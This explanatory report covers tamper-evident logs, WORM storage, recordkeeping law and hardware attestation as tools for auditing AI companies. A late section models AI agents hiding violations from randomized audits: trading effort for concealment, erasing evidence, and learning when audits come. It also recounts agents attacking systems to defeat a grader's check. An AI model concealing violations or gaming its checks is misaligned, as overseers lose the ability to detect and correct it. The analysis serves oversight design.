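Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the prototype on an artificial log of 10,000 events. At each of ten positions in the log, they started a second version and checked whether the software could detect the conflict with the original. It detected all ten conflicts with anchoring, because the second versions did not match the published values, but none without it, because each version was consistent on its own.

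More frequent anchoring leaves less time for tampering but costs more. At one action per second, a company that anchors every 100 actions has up to 100 seconds to rewrite its latest records. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $6,885 per 100,000 actions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring every ten actions on the cheaper network would reduce the time for tampering to ten seconds and cost $22.95. These estimates depend on assumed fees and currency prices.

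An auditor also has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder. Otherwise, the company could publish hashes of the true log from one account and of a false log from another, then show the auditor whichever it preferred. The company must also keep the underlying records, since nobody can reconstruct them from the hashes.

Completeness is an "explicit non-goal" of the system. The blockchain shows when a batch is missing, but not when an action is missing from within a batch, so it can't reveal that an agent's action bypassed the recorder.

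Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test blockchain anchoring against timestamping authorities or transparency logs, but they think these alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Most AI audits meet that condition, since the company and the auditor usually settle terms before work begins. A blockchain is more useful for disputes between strangers, such as two companies whose agents dealt with each other and caused a loss.

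### Legal weight in the European Union

Under the eIDAS regulation, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services, timestamps and ledgers carry more weight in court if they come from "qualified" providers, which national authorities approve and supervise. Under Article 41, courts presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it have not changed.

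Article 45k, added by a 2024 amendment, similarly requires courts to presume that the records in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. Anyone who disputes this must provide evidence. Only qualified providers may run such a ledger, so entries on Bitcoin or Ethereum do not get the presumption. Courts still cannot reject those entries solely because the ledger is electronic or unqualified.

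Neither presumption covers whether a record is true or complete. If the company obtained a qualified timestamp for the false log on 3 March, a court would presume that the log existed that evening and had not changed since, but the company could still have invented the 037.

### Adoption by AI companies

AI companies have made little visible use of these safeguards for the records that auditors need. Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, in a public append-only log. The log helps outsiders check which software Apple has released, but it does not cover test results, agent transcripts or internal decisions. No leading AI developer has publicly committed to sending regular checkpoints of such records to outside witnesses.

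The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts. If OpenAI had lodged checkpoints of its transcript store with an outside witness in July, the investigators could have tested whether anyone had changed the transcripts afterwards. They would still have needed other evidence to find runs that OpenAI never logged.

Proposals are far more common than deployments. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), and *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) all describe ways to use SCITT for agents' records. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (IETF, 2026) would add a Bitcoin timestamp to SCITT statements, and its main example is an AI laboratory that regulators suspect of backdating its registration of a model. All four are Internet-Drafts,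 which anyone can submit to the IETF, so they are not evidence that AI companies use these methods.

A daily checkpoint is only a few dozen bytes and a signature, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Chrome gave certificate authorities a strong reason to use public logs by rejecting unlogged certificates. Most AI auditors lack that leverage because they depend on companies to grant them access voluntarily.

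## Write-once storage and messages kept off the record

Checkpoints can expose a missing record but cannot restore it. WORM storage (write once, read many) keeps the original in place by letting users add and read files but not change or delete them. From 1997 until 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required US brokers that kept electronic records to store them this way under Rule 17a-4.

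### What brokers must keep

The rule sets a minimum period for each kind of record. The main ones, from eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online text, are:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily record of all purchases and sales of securities | 6 years |
| Business messages sent and received, including internal ones | 3 years |
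| Bank statements, written agreements and internal audit papers | 3 years |
| Compliance manuals | Until 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Minute books and articles of incorporation | Life of the firm |

The duty to keep messages covers those about the firm's "business as such", a phrase that the rule barely defines.

A broker must promptly give SEC examiners any of these records on request. Someone must also promise in writing, in advance, to retrieve the records if the broker doesn't provide them. Until 2023, that person had to be an outsider with access to the broker's system. A broker can now name one of its senior executives instead, who may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists.

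Critics of the old arrangement said that an outsider's access exposed firms to data leaks and cyberattacks, according to the SEC (2022). NCC Group, a security company, argued that the outsider gave regulators an independent way to get the records and gave firms a reason to cooperate. NCC Group's argument is stronger when the firm is under suspicion, because the executive responsible for retrieving a record might want to hide it.

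Cloud companies that store brokers' records must also sign an undertaking. The traditional one requires them to supply complete copies, which many said they could not do because customers encrypt their files. The SEC replied that a cloud company can still block a broker's access to its own records. Since the 2022 amendment, a cloud company may instead promise to help regulators as far as it can and not to obstruct them, provided the broker can reach the records without the company's help.

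### From optical disks to audit trails

When the SEC wrote the electronic storage rule in 1997, it had optical disks in mind, such as CD-ROMs. A laser marks a write-once disk permanently, so nobody can erase and reuse it. A dishonest firm could still burn a replacement disk, but the rule requires serial numbers and dates that help examiners tell disks apart.

In 2003, the SEC accepted systems that combined hardware and software to prevent overwriting, and in 2019 it confirmed that software alone was enough. Brokers could then use ordinary cloud storage with a software lock instead of disks that physically could not be overwritten. The people who run the software may be able to remove the lock.

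The 2022 amendment lets brokers do without WORM storage if their system keeps a full audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, the time of each, and the identity of any individual responsible. It must also let the firm recreate the original record.

Brokers complained mainly that they had no use for write-once (WORM) storage beyond satisfying the rule. Their working systems change with every trade, while the WORM copy is a snapshot and harder to search. LPL Financial, a broker, told the SEC that its WORM system was expensive to build and maintain. Even SEC examiners usually asked for data from the working systems. They asked for the WORM copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record, but that is the case an auditor looking for fraud cares about.

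Several trade associations wanted to replace the WORM requirement with a general duty to have appropriate systems and controls, similar to a standard the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, adopted in 2017. The SEC refused because examiners could not test such a duty the way they can test WORM storage or an audit trail, by asking for the original version of an altered record and seeing whether the firm produces it.

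The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once (WORM) storage does. It plausibly does so when an employee edits a record through the firm's ordinary software. But someone who controls that software might change the record and the trail together, and the rule does not require the firm to give hashes of the trail to an outside party.

The required trail also covers only finished records, not drafts, so a broker that updates its trading data all day needs a trail only for changes to the final daily record. An AI company that followed the same rule for a daily test log would not have to keep any trace of edits made during the day.

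WORM storage remains a good choice for records that have no reason to change, such as emails. The SEC allows firms to use it for some records and an audit trail for others.

### How a retention lock works and where it fails

A retention lock is the software version of a write-once disk. In a typical design:

1. The storage software saves a "keep until" date with each file.
2. When someone asks to overwrite or delete the file, the software compares that date with its clock.
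3. If the date has not passed, the software blocks the request. Users can move the date later but not earlier.

Suppose the AI company locks its log of 3 March for three years. An engineer who wants to remove the true midday result in April cannot do so through the storage software. But the lock would also preserve the false number 037 if the engineer had entered that instead.

A company could change records before they are locked. Some brokers, for example, create records in one system and copy them to WORM storage later. Rule 17a-4 requires the storage system to check automatically that it has stored records completely and accurately, but this only confirms that the stored copy matches the record it received. As with timestamps, the company could also lock two versions of a log and show only one, so the auditor needs a list of every stored version and when it was stored.

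Some products offer a weaker setting that lets selected administrators lift the lock, which allows them to correct mistakes such as locking the wrong file for ten years. A stricter setting prevents every user from lifting it, so an auditor should check which setting the company chose and when. Even the strict setting offers limited protection if the company runs the storage on its own machines, since its staff could wipe the disks or replace the software. Storing the files with a cloud provider puts the machines under someone else's control.

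The clock is another weak point. If an administrator can set it forward four years, a three-year lock expires at once and the software will delete the file on request. To prevent this, the system can use a clock that the company's administrators cannot change, or the software can regularly check its clock against an outside source.

Finally, the company might close its cloud account or stop paying. A lock blocks requests to delete individual files, but it does not oblige the cloud company to store them for years without payment, and closing an account can remove both the files and their locks. Rule 17a-4 partly addresses this for brokers. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records for the remaining time, and a cloud company that signs the newer undertaking promises not to obstruct a trustee who is winding up a failed broker. An AI company that uses the same storage product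 voluntarily has no such duty under the rule.

### Business on personal phones

These safeguards don't apply to messages that never enter the archive. Brokers' staff had been discussing business by text message and on apps such as WhatsApp, which regulators call "off-channel" communication. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes the first large penalty, on 17 December 2021, when J.P. Morgan Securities, part of JPMorgan Chase, admitted the facts and agreed to pay $125 million. FX News Group's *CFTC, SEC fine JPMorgan $200M for WhatsApp messages, recordkeeping violations* reported that the CFTC fined JPMorgan another $75 million the same day.

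From at least January 2018 to November 2020, JPMorgan employees often used personal phones and email accounts for business, and the firm preserved none of those messages, according to Banking Exchange's *JPMorgan fined $125m for ‘widespread’ record-keeping failures*. The SEC's order, quoted by the enforcement-case database NYU SEED, says the practice was firm-wide and involved senior employees, whom a firm relies on to enforce its own policy.

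An examiner could not have found the missing messages by searching JPMorgan's archive. The archive might contain a hint of them, such as an email asking a colleague to continue by text. Without such a hint, the examiner would need a copy from the phone of the sender or the recipient, each of whom has one unless they deleted it.

Many other firms had the same problem. From October 2021, the start of fiscal year 2022, to early fiscal year 2025, the SEC brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per action, according to an SEC statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only $71 million of the penalties came in fiscal year 2025, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities*, so the SEC imposed about $2.2 billion in the previous three years.

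Counts for individual years are less reliable. MirrorWeb's *Off-Channel Enforcement*, a blog post by a seller of archiving software, lists 16 firms in September 2022, 11 in 2023, 26 in 2024 and 12 in January 2025. Adding JPMorgan brings the total to only 66, so the list must omit many of the 95 actions.

Penalties per firm fell over time. One group of 26 firms paid $392.75 million, according to A-Team Insight, or about $15 million each. The twelve firms in the January 2025 group paid $63 million, or about $5 million each. Differences in firm size may explain part of the fall, but some firms that settled early thought they had received worse terms. According to MirrorWeb, sixteen of them challenged their penalties in April 2025. The SEC refused to reopen the settlements. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC reasoned that better terms for later firms did not justify changing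 earlier agreements.

### The dispute over the fines

The industry and some SEC commissioners objected that the agency was punishing firms over paperwork. In September 2024, commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from one of the cases because they doubted that firms had any "achievable path to compliance", according to Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). A firm can forbid business texts and discipline staff who send them, but it cannot easily see what staff type on their own phones.

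Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during most of the crackdown, defended it by saying that books and records help control a firm's risks. His successor, Paul Atkins, said that such cases had used resources out of proportion to any harm to investors. ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025) quotes both men. In its statement on its 2025 results, published in April 2026, the SEC went further, saying that the 95 actions had identified no direct harm to investors and had brought them no benefit.

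The lack of proven harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because the SEC charged these firms with failing to keep messages, which it could prove without knowing what the messages contained. A firm also cannot use its archive to show that messages it did not keep were harmless. The objection is stronger against the size of the fines, especially if even a careful firm could not have prevented every text.

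Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reported that the fines had also increased firms' efforts to comply, a benefit that a count of harmed investors would not include.

In October 2025, regulators were still fining firms, though at what ThinkAdvisor called a much slower pace. Uyeda told a conference of investment advisers in 2026 that the SEC would no longer prioritize cases involving only off-channel messages, according to Nicodemus (2026). Sullivan (2026) reported in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, had not made the same shift by August 2026. A broker that moved its business back to WhatsApp would therefore still be taking a risk.

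SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, has also asked the SEC to change the rule itself. Its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) would narrow the range of messages that firms must keep and drop the cloud companies' undertakings. SIFMA argues that the rules were originally about formal, written messages to clients on matters of substance, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The present text is much broader, since it expressly includes communications between a firm's own offices. SIFMA also says that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used the undertakings, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. But rare use does not make them worthless, because regulators would need them most when a broker fails or refuses to cooperate.

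The SEC put two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The SEC appears not to have published either proposal by the end of November.

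## Destroyed records and the law against destruction

Rule 17a-4 applies to brokers, but most other companies can delete most of their records at any time until they expect an investigation or a lawsuit. In the autumn of 2001, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen kept shredding documents after it expected an investigation, and the US Congress responded by creating new criminal offenses for destroying records.

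### Andersen's Enron files

Andersen audited Enron, an energy-trading company whose accounts hid large losses. Enron paid Andersen $58 million in 2000. Andersen's document policy told staff to keep only what supported the final audit opinion and to destroy drafts and notes once the audit was over. Staff widely ignored the policy. It also prohibited destruction when litigation was threatened, and gave SEC investigations as an example.

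The sequence below comes from the appeal court's opinion in *United States of America versus Arthur Andersen, LLP* (Higginbotham, 2004) and the government's brief to the Supreme Court in *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States* (Clement, Wray and Collery).

| Date in 2001 | What Andersen knew | What its people did |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 October | Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable" | Michael Odom, a Houston partner, urged staff to follow the document policy |
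| 12 October | Temple entered Enron in the firm's legal tracking system as a government investigation | Minutes later, she suggested reminding the Enron team of the policy |
| 19–20 October | Enron passed on a letter from the SEC about its inquiry | Temple repeated the reminder, and accountants deleted hundreds of emails |
| 23–25 October | Enron's chief executive mentioned the inquiry and possible lawsuits on a call with analysts | David Duncan, who led the Enron team, ordered everyone to comply, and shredding peaked |
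| 8–9 November | The SEC served a subpoena on Andersen | Duncan's assistant told the team to stop shredding |

Odom told staff that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great", because anything that might have interested somebody would be gone.

Andersen's Houston office sent almost two tons of paper for shredding. According to a chart that prosecutors showed the jury, the loads had stayed below 500 pounds for most of the year but reached nearly 2,500 pounds on 25 October. Staff also deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, at least three times the usual number.

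Andersen did not deny the shredding. Its lawyers said that Duncan wanted to tidy his files before his superiors visited from Chicago, and that the survival of many documents showed that nobody had searched for embarrassing ones. About 1,660 boxes of desk files survived, but this shows only that the purge was incomplete, since nobody could compare the surviving papers with the shredded ones. The tidying explanation also fits poorly with the policy, which barred staff from destroying anything in this situation.

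### The conviction and its reversal

On 15 June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen under section 1512(b) of the federal criminal code, which made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. The sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The damage to the firm's business was far worse. By the end of August, when Andersen stopped auditing public companies, fewer than 3,000 of its 28,000 US partners and employees remained, according to Brickey (2004).

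The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005 because the trial judge had told the jury to require too little proof of intent. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* sets out three requirements that the instructions had missed:

- Andersen's people had to know that they were doing wrong. The judge had said that the jury could convict even if the firm sincerely believed its conduct was lawful.
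- They had to intend more than to "impede" an investigation. A manager who tells staff to follow an ordinary retention policy may impede a future investigation without doing anything wrong.
- They had to have a particular official proceeding in mind, even if it had not yet begun.

Legal experts told the New York Times that the Court's ruling had left open whether Andersen acted with criminal intent. A properly instructed jury might well have convicted the firm, given what Temple wrote in her notes. But prosecutors chose not to retry a firm that had almost ceased to exist. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2002, withdrew his plea.

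### The Sarbanes-Oxley offences

By 2005, the ruling mattered less for future cases. Hasnas, in *Significant Meaninglessness*, called it meaningless for practical purposes because Congress had already superseded the relevant part of the old statute with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. One weakness of section 1512(b) was that it covered someone who persuaded others to shred documents, but not someone who shredded them alone. The new offences do not depend on persuasion:

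| Section | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1519 | Altering, destroying, hiding or falsifying a record, document or tangible object, or making a false entry in one | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal agency's matter or a bankruptcy case | 20 years |
| 1512(c)(1) | Altering, destroying or hiding a record, document or other object | Corruptly, with intent to keep it out of an official proceeding or impair its integrity | 20 years |
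| 1512(c)(2) | Otherwise obstructing an official proceeding | Corruptly | 20 years |

Section 1519 is the broadest provision for records. It covers destruction by a person who contemplates a federal investigation, so shredding can be illegal even before a subpoena arrives. Andersen had argued that an informal SEC inquiry was not an "official proceeding", but section 1519 avoids that dispute by covering any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Margulis and Kaufman (2005) therefore advised companies to follow their retention policies all the time, not only when trouble appears, and to decide in advance when to suspend routine destruction.

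The ban on false entries also covers records that were false from the start, which tamper-evident logs cannot detect. An engineer who enters 037 instead of 137 to mislead a federal agency commits a crime. Deceiving a private evaluator such as METR would probably not violate the ban unless the company also had a federal matter in mind.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed both sections. *Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned John Yates, a fisherman who had caught undersized red grouper in the Gulf of Mexico. An inspector told him to keep the fish as evidence, but Yates had a crew member throw them overboard. Prosecutors won a conviction under section 1519, arguing that a fish is a "tangible object". The Court threw out that conviction by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that "tangible object" covers only objects used to record or preserve information,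 and the fifth reached the same result on similar grounds. Under this ruling, section 1519 still covers a hard drive of transcripts but might not cover a robot's broken arm.

*Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned section 1512(c)(2), a broadly worded provision that prosecutors had used against people who entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and disrupted Congress as it certified the presidential election. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the section covers only conduct that impairs records, documents, objects or other things for use in an official proceeding, or attempts to do so. Disrupting a proceeding is therefore not enough, but tampering with records for use in one is still an offence. The Court said that the section could also cover creating false evidence, which section 1512(c)(1) does not mention.

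### Auditors' working papers

Congress also made financial auditors keep the kind of documents that Andersen had shredded. Under section 1520, an auditor of a public company must keep its working papers for five years, and anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks this rule faces up to ten years in prison. The SEC's rule extends the period to seven years and covers emails and memos containing conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data from the audit, including those that contradict the auditor's final view on a significant matter. Andersen's policy had been for staff to discard most of that material.

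A PCAOB standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, sets a deadline after which auditors may add to the file but not remove anything. Each addition must show its date, author and reason. Even so, in 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for misconduct that included altering working papers before an inspection. None of the standard's duties extends to AI evaluators.

### When a company must start preserving evidence

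Civil courts have a separate remedy for spoliation, which means destroying or altering evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In US federal courts, the duty begins when a company reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a series of rulings in 2003 and 2004, Judge Shira Scheindlin worked out what the duty to preserve evidence requires. Laura Zubulake, a stock trader, accused the bank of sex discrimination and filed a formal charge in August 2001. Scheindlin held that the duty had begun by April, because nearly everyone who worked with Zubulake already expected her to sue. From then on, UBS had to impose a "litigation hold", which means suspending routine deletion and telling the relevant staff to keep their files. It also had to keep any backup tapes that it knew held the files of people central to the dispute, but not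 every backup tape.

In Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, UBS's lawyers told staff to preserve emails, but some employees deleted them anyway. Zubulake's side recovered some of the emails from backup tapes, but others were lost permanently. Judge Scheindlin ruled in 2004 that lawyers must not only tell staff to preserve records but also check that they do. She told the jury that it could infer that the missing emails would have hurt UBS, and in 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

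Federal courts disagreed about whether mere negligence could justify that inference. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set a common standard for electronic records. It applies if a party had a duty to preserve the data for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps and lost them, and if nobody can restore or replace them. The available sanctions then depend on harm and intent:

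1. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion.
2. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the data, the judge may presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

This protects companies from losing a case because of a careless mistake, but it also makes automatic deletion attractive. An employee who picks out damaging messages to delete leaves signs of intent, while a company can describe software that erases everything after a day as routine housekeeping.

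### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system similarly deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched history on. When Epic Games and others sued Google over its app store, Google let each employee under the litigation hold decide which conversations to save, and many saved very few.

In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google could have switched chat history on for all of these employees, had chosen not to, and had intended to keep the messages out of the litigation. He later told the jury in the Epic case that it could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic that December. The jury had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the inference contributed to the verdict.

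Two other judges criticised the deletions without imposing sanctions. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and said that sanctions would not change that conclusion. Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed no sanctions in April 2025, in a case about Google's advertising technology. Google had begun saving the chats of employees under a hold in February 2023, but this did not restore earlier messages. Across the three cases, the penalty for deleting the same kind of record ranged from a warning to a damaging jury instruction.

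### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

In a copyright case against OpenAI, the court acted before the records were gone. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, in which case the surviving logs would understate the copying.

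On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order might conflict with privacy laws and broke its promises to users, who tell ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships. It also denied deleting anything because of the publishers' lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not give the publishers access to the logs, but keeping sensitive conversations for longer still increases the risk that they will be stolen or later disclosed.

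The parties then agreed that the general duty to keep new chats would end on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside. The dispute moved to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. A sample is a better compromise than indefinite retention for measuring how often a model does something, but it would be much less useful for investigating one dangerous conversation, which it would probably miss.

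### When audits encourage concealment

Prison terms and adverse inferences deter the destruction of records only if someone can prove the destruction. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this problem for AI agents. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it takes the unauthorised one, how much effort to put into hiding the evidence. The company running the agent chooses how often to audit it and how severely the training objective penalises a detected violation. The agent knows the odds of an audit and picks whatever scores best under that objective.

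A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main result. An agent scores 0 points if it obeys and gains 10 if it commits a violation. An audit always detects an open violation, and the agent then loses 100 points. The agent can give up 4 points to hide the evidence, which lowers an audit's chance of detecting the violation to 20%.

| Chance of an audit | Average score, open violation | Average score, hidden violation | Best choice | Chance of being caught |
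|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | 5.2 | Violate openly | 4% |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | Violate and hide it | 2% |
| 40% | −30 | −2 | Obey | None |

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 10% makes this agent hide its violations rather than stop them, which halves its chance of being caught. An auditor who saw fewer detections might wrongly conclude that behaviour had improved. Other agents that gain less from violations, or lose more by hiding them, would start to obey at 10%, so stricter auditing can reduce violations while making the remaining ones harder to find.

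To deter the agent in the example, the audit rate must reach p, where

p = (gain − cost of hiding) / (chance that an audit detects the hidden violation × penalty)

This gives (10 − 4) / (0.2 × 100), or 30%. A penalty of 1,000 would reduce the rate to 3%. A human offender's wealth limits fines, but a company can set any penalty in an agent's training objective. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

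If the agent can give up 4 points for complete erasure, the chance of detection is zero and the formula has no finite answer. The agent gains 6 points however often the company audits and however large the penalty is. The company has to make erasure take more points than the agent gains from the violation, or make violating less attractive. For example, if the agent earned 7 points by stopping honestly, a perfectly hidden violation would no longer be worthwhile.

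An agent that knows about audits in advance can avoid the penalty. Suppose it can give up 1 point to learn whether an audit is coming, and then commits a violation only when none is. It gains on average unless the company audits at least 90% of the time. A larger penalty does not help, because the agent never commits a violation when it expects an audit.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face incident. Many agents already had the answers they needed but expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they attacked other systems to learn how to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The worst penalty the agents anticipated was disqualification, which could only make them lose credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so honest work was likely to earn no credit either. Evidence of the main violation survived,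 and Gans and Holden blame the incident on the small penalty and a grader that was fixed in advance.

Gans and Holden's paper makes a theoretical prediction and does not measure how often real agents conceal things, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. The incident fits their model but does not test it, because they wrote the paper afterwards. Real agents may also misjudge the chance of an audit or act from habits learned in training. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into the objective need not change which action an agent prefers.

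Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model of training. When a monitor misses some cheating, a penalty for detected cheating can favour agents that hide it. On impossible tasks where cheating and hiding it take little effort, detection must be almost certain to prevent this. Hochberg also finds that rewarding an honest report that a task cannot be solved does not always favour concealment.

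Gans and Holden say that the same mechanisms apply to people. Google's chats were deleted automatically, so the author of a damaging message could hide it without effort or penalty, and a larger fine for the underlying conduct would have done little to deter someone who trusted the deletion. The inference that Donato allowed penalized the deletion itself, which was possible because the court could establish that the chats had existed.

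## Hardware and software attestation

Attestation gives an auditor a signed statement of which code and model files ran, and the signer can be a chip that the company's engineers do not control. Hash chains, witnesses and locked storage would preserve the false "Release version" label on the 14:20 test of 3 March, which the engineers ran on a version with an extra filter. Laws against destroying records also do not help an auditor find out which model a company tested.

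### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets an auditor check over a network what software a machine has loaded. It relies on a chip that holds a secret signing key and is designed so that nobody, including the machine's owner, can copy the key out. The chip's maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.

As the machine starts, it computes the hash of each piece of software before running it. Engineers call this measuring. The chip combines the hashes in a register, a small store that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it:

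new value = H(old value || hash of the next piece of software)

This is the hash chain from earlier, kept inside a chip. Suppose the toy hashes of the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), the operating system and the testing software are 214, 530 and 377. The register starts at 000:

- H(000214) = 724
- H(724530) = 928
- H(928377) = 603

If the company had modified the testing software so that its hash was 912, the last step would have given 178. The auditor checks the register as follows:

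1. The auditor picks a random number, say 482, and sends it to the machine as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the register value and the challenge together.
3. The auditor checks the signature with the chip's public key, and checks the maker's certificate for that key.
4. The auditor confirms that the signed challenge is 482. Otherwise, the company could replay a statement from a day when the machine was running the right software.
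5. The auditor compares the register value with the expected one, 603.

The last step is often the hardest. To work out the expected value, the auditor needs exact copies of all the measured software, and every update changes that value. The auditor also has to inspect the software, because a matching hash shows only that the machine loaded a particular program. If the program with the hash 377 undercounts harmful answers, the machine will pass attestation and still undercount them.

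### From security chips to protected processors

Most business computers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that can attest to what software the machine loaded. Its register records only what was loaded, so an administrator who alters the software in memory afterwards may leave the register unchanged. The company could also use an unaltered machine to answer the auditor's challenges while it runs the tests on another.

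A better defence against both tricks is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine and its administrator. When it starts, its software creates a new key pair and includes the public key in the attested statement. The auditor then encrypts the test with that key. Only the machine that answered the challenge can decrypt the test, so a stand-in that answered the challenge would also have to run the test.

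*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two generations of trusted execution environments. Older ones, such as Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone, protect a single program and have little memory. Newer ones, such as AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and AWS Nitro, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and can hold a small AI model.

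Large models run on AI accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's H100 GPU supports confidential computing, which means running work inside a protected environment. The GPU has its own signing key, so the auditor checks separate attestations for the CPU and the GPU.

Model size is still a problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the H100's protection did not extend across several GPUs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI, current products are typically still unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) take up several terabytes.

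### A sealed test with a signed result

Suppose the auditor wants to repeat the test of 1,000 dangerous requests. The company doesn't want to hand over its model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the requests, since the company could train the model to refuse exactly those. Both check the attestation of a protected environment and then send it their files in encrypted form. The environment runs the test, counts 137 harmful answers, and has the chip sign these values:

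| Signed value | Toy hash or number | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the environment | 603 | Rebuilds the software from its published source |
| Model files, including filters | 245 | Compares it with the hash of the model that customers use |
| Test code and requests | 318 | Hashes the original copy |
| Output, 137 | 598 | Hashes the reported result |
| Challenge | 482 | Compares it with the number sent |

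If the company later reports 037, the output hash will be 637, which will not match. If it drops the hundred hardest requests, the test hash will change. The version with the extra filter would have a different model hash, perhaps 871.

That last check requires the auditor to know the hash of the model that customers use. If the company supplies 871 as the hash of its release version, the attestation will confirm that the tested model matches it, and the auditor will be no better off than with the false label in the log.

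### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of such an audit on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Their design has three stages:

1. Preparation, which is optional. Many protected environments are too small for the full model, so software inside one compresses the model by storing its numbers less precisely. The environment then signs the hashes of both versions.
2. Audit. The company and the auditor load their encrypted files into a fresh environment. It isolates the model and the test code so that neither can interfere with the measurements, runs the test, and publishes the signed result in a transparency log.
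3. Use. Another environment serves the model to customers. It fetches the audit result from the log and stops if the company loads a model with a different hash. Each customer gets a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result.

The third stage adds the missing comparison with the product by letting customers check that the company is serving the audited model. The company would have to agree to run its whole service inside protected environments.

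The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues compared the prototype with an unprotected server of the same price and with a GPU running an uncompressed version of the model. Speeds and costs are for processing tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| | Protected environment | Unprotected server, same price | GPU |
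|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

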